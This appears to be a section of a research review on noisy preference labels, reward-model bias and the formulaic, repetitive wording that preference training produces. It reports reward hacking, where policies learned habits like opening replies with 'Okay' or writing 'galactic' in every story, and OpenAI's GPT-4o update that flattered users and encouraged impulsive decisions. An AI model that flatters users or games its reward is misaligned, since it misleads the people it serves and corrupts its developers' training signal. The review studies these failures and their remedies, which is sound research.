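Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied when models still learn preferences from noisy labels. They trained Llama models with DPO, IPO and SLiC on statements that express a particular behaviour, such as a desire to remove safety precautions, and varied the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. They also tried labels that were more likely to be wrong on close calls. With both kinds of noise, accuracy depended on how far apart the model's internal representations were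 for statements that did and did not express the behaviour. Accuracy stayed high up to a considerable noise rate when the representations were well separated, but began to fall towards chance much sooner when they were close together.

Im and Li measured only whether a model picked the right answer, and did not test smoothing or examine any writing. But their result suggests that softening the labels will not stop a model from learning to prefer an easily recognised feature. A stock phrase is probably such a feature, since the same words appear each time. If so, a model could still learn to favour the phrase under heavy smoothing, while failing to learn subtler preferences about accuracy or relevance.

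### Losses that treat pairs differently

Label smoothing applies the same ε to every pair. Several later methods try to work out which labels deserve less trust. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists some of them:

| Method | Treatment of doubtful labels |
|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Trains for robustness to shifts in the data |
| ROPO | Reduces the influence of uncertain pairs and filters out noisy ones |
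| R3M | Treats wrong labels as rare outliers |
| PerpCorrect | Looks for wrong labels by comparing how predictable the two responses are to a language model, then corrects them |

The paper's own method learns a weight for each pair. *Sail into the Headwind* takes a different approach to unreliable labels.

In that 2024 paper, Rashidinejad and Tian trace reward hacking to chance fluctuations in the dataset, which can make a poor response look good or a decent one look poor. They use labels that change during training. Chance fluctuations are again random errors, so a habit that labellers reward consistently would not look like a chance fluctuation.

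*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the assumption that all labels are equally likely to be flipped. It models labelling as two stages, in which a person forms a true preference and the label may then be reversed, with a probability that depends on the case. The method estimates this probability and corrects the loss for it. In principle, this could correct a bias towards a phrase, if the estimate showed that labels tend to flip in the phrase's favour. Such an estimate is hard to get, because recorded labels alone do not show whether people liked the phrase or chose it by mistake.

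*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most earlier methods treat each label as right or wrong, although some pairs contain no useful preference. It separates correct, flipped and uninformative pairs, so that uninformative ones need not push the policy in either direction. A pair of equally good answers that differ only in a stock closing line would belong in the uninformative group, provided the method recognises it.

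*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's scores. A more cautious version maximises the worst-case improvement across all the reward models that fit the labels well enough. Like the worst-case rule for ensembles, this offers little protection if every plausible reward model rewards the phrase.

### Ignoring weak preferences

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, designed a loss for soft labels that is unusually relevant to boilerplate. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes that a label q may be somewhat wrong and trains against the worst case within a certain range. If the model favours response A, the loss lowers A's label to

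q − √(ρ q(1 − q))

and if the model favours B, it raises A's label by the same amount. The developer chooses ρ, which sets how much error to allow for.

When q is close to one half, this adjustment is large enough to remove the preference. With ρ = 0.1 and a label of 60%, the label falls to about 45% whenever the model favours A and rises to about 75% whenever it favours B. Either way, training pushes the gap back to zero:

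| Soft label | Ordinary target gap | DPO-PRO target gap, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 |

With this ρ, any label between about 35% and 65% leads to a gap of zero. A calibrated judge's slight preference for a phrase would therefore add no bonus, while strong preferences would keep most of their effect. These gaps follow from the formula, and Kim and colleagues did not test the method on stock phrases. The method would help much less with a judge that is 99% confident about everything, and it leaves hard labels unchanged.

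Their experiments used a small Phi-3 model and soft labels from a reward model. To add noise at rate α, they replaced each label q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), the same formula that label smoothing applies to hard labels. At α = 0.6, the formula makes the labels favour the worse response.

| Win rate judged by GPT-4o-mini | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
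| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |

DPO-PRO had an advantage only when the labels favored the worse response, where a method that learns less from the labels should do better. Kim and colleagues also measured quality with a reward model and write that DPO-PRO beat both other methods at every noise level, but their figures show it behind both at α = 0.3.

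On a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with label noise at α = 0.3, against 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, it won only 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. Such a large improvement with noisier labels is odd, so these results need replication.

### Correcting the judge

Outside evidence about quality can reveal a consistent bias that the labels alone cannot. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses a small amount of this evidence to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a preference from an AI judge's internal activity instead of relying on its stated verdict. In one comparison, a probe given 256 human labels beat both a majority vote over five verdicts and a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. The advantage came from benchmarks where surface features could mislead the judge, and it almost disappeared on the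 others.

The researchers then used DPO to train policies on either the probe's labels or the judge's verdicts. Policies trained on the probe's labels were more accurate on a gold test in four of five settings and equally accurate in the fifth. Unlike experiments that flip labels at random, this one tests against consistent errors, but it still measures how accurately a policy ranks responses, not how often it repeats itself.

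### A direct measure of repetition

No published study appears to have counted stock phrases with and without label smoothing. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) comes closest. It measures formulaic writing before and after preference training, but it uses only hard labels.

The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. An AI judge compared pairs of responses of similar length twice, and the researchers kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which its verdicts agreed. In the first round, they trained the model with DPO on 89 pairs. A measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, and the trained model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons with the original, lost two and tied four.

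The judges mentioned repetition more often than any other flaw, so the labels favoured less repetitive responses. This is why training on hard labels reduced formulaic writing in this small experiment. Keeping only the pairs with consistent verdicts removed some of the judges' random errors, but it would not have removed a consistent preference for a stock phrase.

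## 2023 to 2026: do the labels themselves favour formulaic answers?

In the small DPO experiment on formulaic writing, repetition fell because the AI judges preferred responses with less of it. If labellers favour a stock phrase, the same training will spread it. Boilerplate can therefore come from reward-model error, where the reward model scores a phrase higher even though labellers have no preference for it. It can also come from labeller preference, where people or AI judges consistently choose responses with the phrase and the reward model learns this correctly.

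Smoothing and ensembling should work differently in the two cases:

| | Reward-model error | Labeller preference |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise equal responses | Labellers choose the phrase about half the time | Labellers choose it more than half the time |
| More labels | The mistaken bonus tends to shrink | The reward model learns the bonus more precisely |
| Softer labels | Can help if the model was fitting stray labels | The bonus shrinks but keeps its direction |
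| Ensembling | Removes errors that differ between models | Every model learns the same bonus |

*PIRA* reduced scattered errors by averaging a reward model's scores over six evaluation instructions instead of one. The model's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 74.4%, and the standard deviation of that accuracy fell from 1.8 to 1.2 points. The gold reward also kept rising during reinforcement learning, but it came from a larger reward model, so the test could not detect a bias that both models shared.

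An ensemble can fail because the labels are biased or because its reward models share an error that no labeller made, so researchers have to check the labels to find the cause. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the spread of lists looks like reward-model error, because raters had no visible preference for them. The Reddit summaries may have doubled in length for both reasons: raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward model extended that preference to lengths the raters had rarely seen.

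### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each response was to two base models (language models without fine-tuning).

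Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful. When it was more predictable by one standard deviation, its odds of being preferred were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, which is a win rate of about 59%. The effect remained across all 28,283 pairs when the researchers controlled for correctness. The preference is slight, but in the earlier calculation a 60% win rate was enough to raise a phrase from 2% of responses to 53% at λ = 0.1.

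Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Predictable text may be clearer or better organised. If so, raters were right to prefer it, and part of the estimated bias is a preference for real quality.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* used four preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, and agreement there was 58% to 60%, so the pattern is not confined to human raters. This test did not control for correctness.

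To see what the bias does in training, suppose raters' preferences reflect true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

r = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

Putting this into the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(true quality / λ)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which exaggerates the starting model's favourites. Suppose the model knows nine equally good jokes about coffee and tells one of them 20% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time:

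| Exponent | Share of the most typical joke |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 94% |

In this example, the jokes collapse towards a single joke even though the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect.

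The strength of the effect in practice is less certain. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65 for the two base models, are for the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, an estimate of 0.57 becomes an α of 0.0057. The exponent is then only 1.06 at λ = 0.1, but 6.7 at λ = 0.001, the value in Anthropic's 2022 settings. For long responses, typicality bias alone therefore produces a collapse only under very strong optimisation.

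Formulaic text also has sources other than preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, and some models end up more varied than the text they should match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an open model that kept writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

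### Approval of one answer at a time

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

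Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it trusted the users' response and released the update.

This looks like labeller preference. Users approved of flattering answers when they rated them, so a more accurate model of those ratings would have rewarded flattery at least as much. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The evidence is limited because OpenAI called its assessment early, changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of the ratings.

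A year later, OpenAI traced a much narrower habit to a reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

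OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Typicality bias cannot explain this, since a base model would not predict goblins in an ordinary answer. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful. OpenAI does not report whether people preferred the responses with goblins, so the reward may have scored each response correctly or may have overrated a superficial sign of playfulness.

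The habit spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which it reused the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins.

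OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The effects of a reward that starts in one small part of training can evidently persist after the reward is removed.

### Similar answers from different models

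If many developers' labellers share the same tastes, those developers' models should give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

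Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question resemble each other regardless of what produced them. When they compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be.

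Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new sample from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. If anything, their correction makes the river look more like boilerplate, although the models still produce alternatives.

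Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so the similarity could come from shared pretraining text or from developers training on each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues also collected more direct evidence about preferences. They asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of responses, and the people often disagreed. Reward models and AI judges tracked average human opinion less well on pairs that people considered about equal in quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any two sets of scores correlate less when the range of quality is narrow. But Jiang and colleagues also report that reward models gave clearly different scores to responses that people rated about the same.

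That is reward-model error, and softer labels should help with it because they keep the target reward gap between two answers small when people are almost evenly split. They help much less with the flattering GPT-4o update, where many users tended to prefer the same kind of answer.

### What a comparison leaves out

A labeller who compares two answers to one prompt does not know whether a phrase in one of them also appeared in a thousand other conversations, so the label cannot reflect that repetition. Rewriting the judge's principles does not change this, because the judge still applies them to one comparison at a time.

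Suppose a comforting phrase improves a response by 0.4 when it is rare, but by less as users see it more often. If f is the share of responses that contain the phrase, it adds 0.4 − f to the value of each one. Labellers who see one comparison at a time report only the 0.4, so their labels omit the loss from repetition.

| Responses with the phrase (f) | Average learned bonus, 0.4f | Average true value, f(0.4 − f) |
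|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The phrase does the most good when it appears in 20% of responses, but the average learned reward keeps rising until it appears in all of them. The reward model gives the phrase a fixed bonus, so the average score is a straight line in f, the share of responses that contain the phrase. Label smoothing would make that line less steep, and labels from sixteen principles or five judges would measure its slope more accurately. Neither would make the bonus depend on f, since the labels would be the same whether the phrase appeared in 2% of conversations or in all of them. A KL penalty could hold the phrase at 20% for some value of λ, but only by coincidence, because the penalty depends on how often the starting model uses the phrase and not on how often users will tolerate it.

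In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that had learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists. Over 200 steps of training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The researchers remark that one such opening is harmless but using it in most replies is a problem. When they trained the same Qwen model to write short stories, with a reward model fitted to human preferences, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

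The habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

A reward model can detect repetition within a conversation if its input includes the earlier turns. Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and scoring each reply with the previous ones as context. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the learned score kept climbing. The policy also developed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. Even a reward model that penalised every repetition within a conversation would have no record of what the policy had written to other people, or to the same person a week earlier.

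### Narrow output from a correct reward

Strong optimisation reduces variety even if the reward is correct. Suppose two good answers start out equally likely and have true scores of 1.0 and 0.8. Under the exact solution, the better one appears 88% of the time at λ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.02.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A model best meets that goal by giving the top-scoring answer every time. The KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not by itself preserve more variety, although researchers usually expect it to.

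### When the same wording is right

Some replies should repeat the same wording. Somebody in immediate danger should get the emergency number and advice that experts have checked, and a model that varied its wording just to avoid repetition could make the reply worse. Even in Anthropic's 2022 samples, the offer of support suited the two users who described abuse.

Frequency alone does not identify boilerplate. A crisis line that appears in every reply about self-harm and none about cooking is useful, while a reassurance that appears in 60% of replies on both topics is boilerplate. OpenAI had to make this kind of distinction when it searched for creature words. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the model's habit of mentioning creatures, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

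The argument about single comparisons does not apply to phrases that don't fit the prompt. A labeller can see the mismatch, so better instructions or more attentive judges could reduce misplaced reassurance. A phrase that is mildly welcome on every prompt but tiresome when repeated across many responses is harder to correct, because the training signal needs information from outside the comparison.

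### Correcting the preference data

One way to change the signal is to add comparisons in which the reply with the unwanted habit is rejected. Baldo and colleagues did this after their counselling run, using a list of 20 habits that another language model had found in the policy's replies. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model.

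A policy trained on the new reward model over-optimised in the same way: its benchmark score rose and then fell. Most of the habits it developed were new. The two reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on held-out comparisons, so this common check would not have distinguished them.

The result suggests that correcting known biases one batch at a time leaves plenty of others to exploit. It may somewhat understate how well debiasing can work, because the original reward model helped choose the preferred replies and could have passed on its remaining biases. Fresh judgements from psychologists would have been a stronger test.

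### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' main proposal, Dynalize, corrects the reward while the policy is training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, together with their reward-model scores.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a rule against one if it finds the habit on at least two prompts.
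3. A smaller model checks every new response against the current rules, and each broken rule costs the response 0.5 points of reward.
4. The system drops a rule once none of the sampled responses break it.

Reading responses across prompts supplies some of the information that preference labels lack, but the sample is small. By a simple calculation, a phrase that appears at random in 2% of responses would occur in two or more of the 16 prompts' responses only about 13% of the time, compared with 99% for a phrase in 20% of responses. The method therefore tends to act after a habit has spread. "Okay" became more common at first with Dynalize too, until a rule explicitly covered it.

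The penalty is also fixed at 0.5 points. If the reward model's scores keep their Bradley-Terry scale, this outweighs the 0.41-point bonus for a habit with a 60% win rate, but not the 1.10-point bonus for one with a 75% win rate.

In both tasks, the policy trained with Dynalize earned lower scores from the reward model and higher ones from the benchmark:

| | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
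| Counselling benchmark (1 to 6), peak | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Story benchmark (0 to 100), peak | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story benchmark, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

One of the counselling benchmark's five criteria is natural language, free of repeated phrases and templates. With the reward model alone, the rating for this criterion fell from 3.29 at the policy's overall peak to 2.52 late in training, the largest drop of the five. With Dynalize it ended at 3.66. By the end, replies showed on average more than four of the 20 habits without the penalties and fewer than two with them. These are among the few direct measurements of how well a remedy reduces boilerplate.

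The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the rules and graded the benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize. With two other graders, Dynalize's advantage on the counselling conversations was at least as large. The researchers do not report such a check for the stories.

Dynalize also improved results with the retrained reward model and in the multi-turn runs. However, it requires an extra check of every response, and it can only penalise habits that a language model identifies as bad. If the model writing the rules had the same bias towards comforting phrases as the reward model, it might not write rules against them.

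### Rewards for variety

Other researchers reward variety directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that an answer's reward falls as it becomes more common. Training settles when this ratio is the same for every outcome, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its original reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would appear 56% and 44% of the time, whereas maximising the average reward would leave only the first. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near its starting model, not to prevent collapse.

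MARA, the reward change that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed, improved variety and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead gives the policy mode tokens, which specify which of several kinds of answer to produce, and uses reinforcement learning to train it to give varied answers with these tokens.

Simple changes to the prompt can recover some variety without further training. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request did. Listing the probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers worked about as well or better. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised measured variety through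 prompting. Preference training evidently made the alternatives less likely without eliminating them.

Most of these methods encourage different answers to the same prompt, so they don't directly target boilerplate, which is wording repeated across different prompts. A model could offer five different jokes about coffee and still introduce each one, and every recipe and travel plan, with the same cheerful line. To discourage that line, the reward would have to fall as the line became more common across all conversations, except for wording that ought to repeat.
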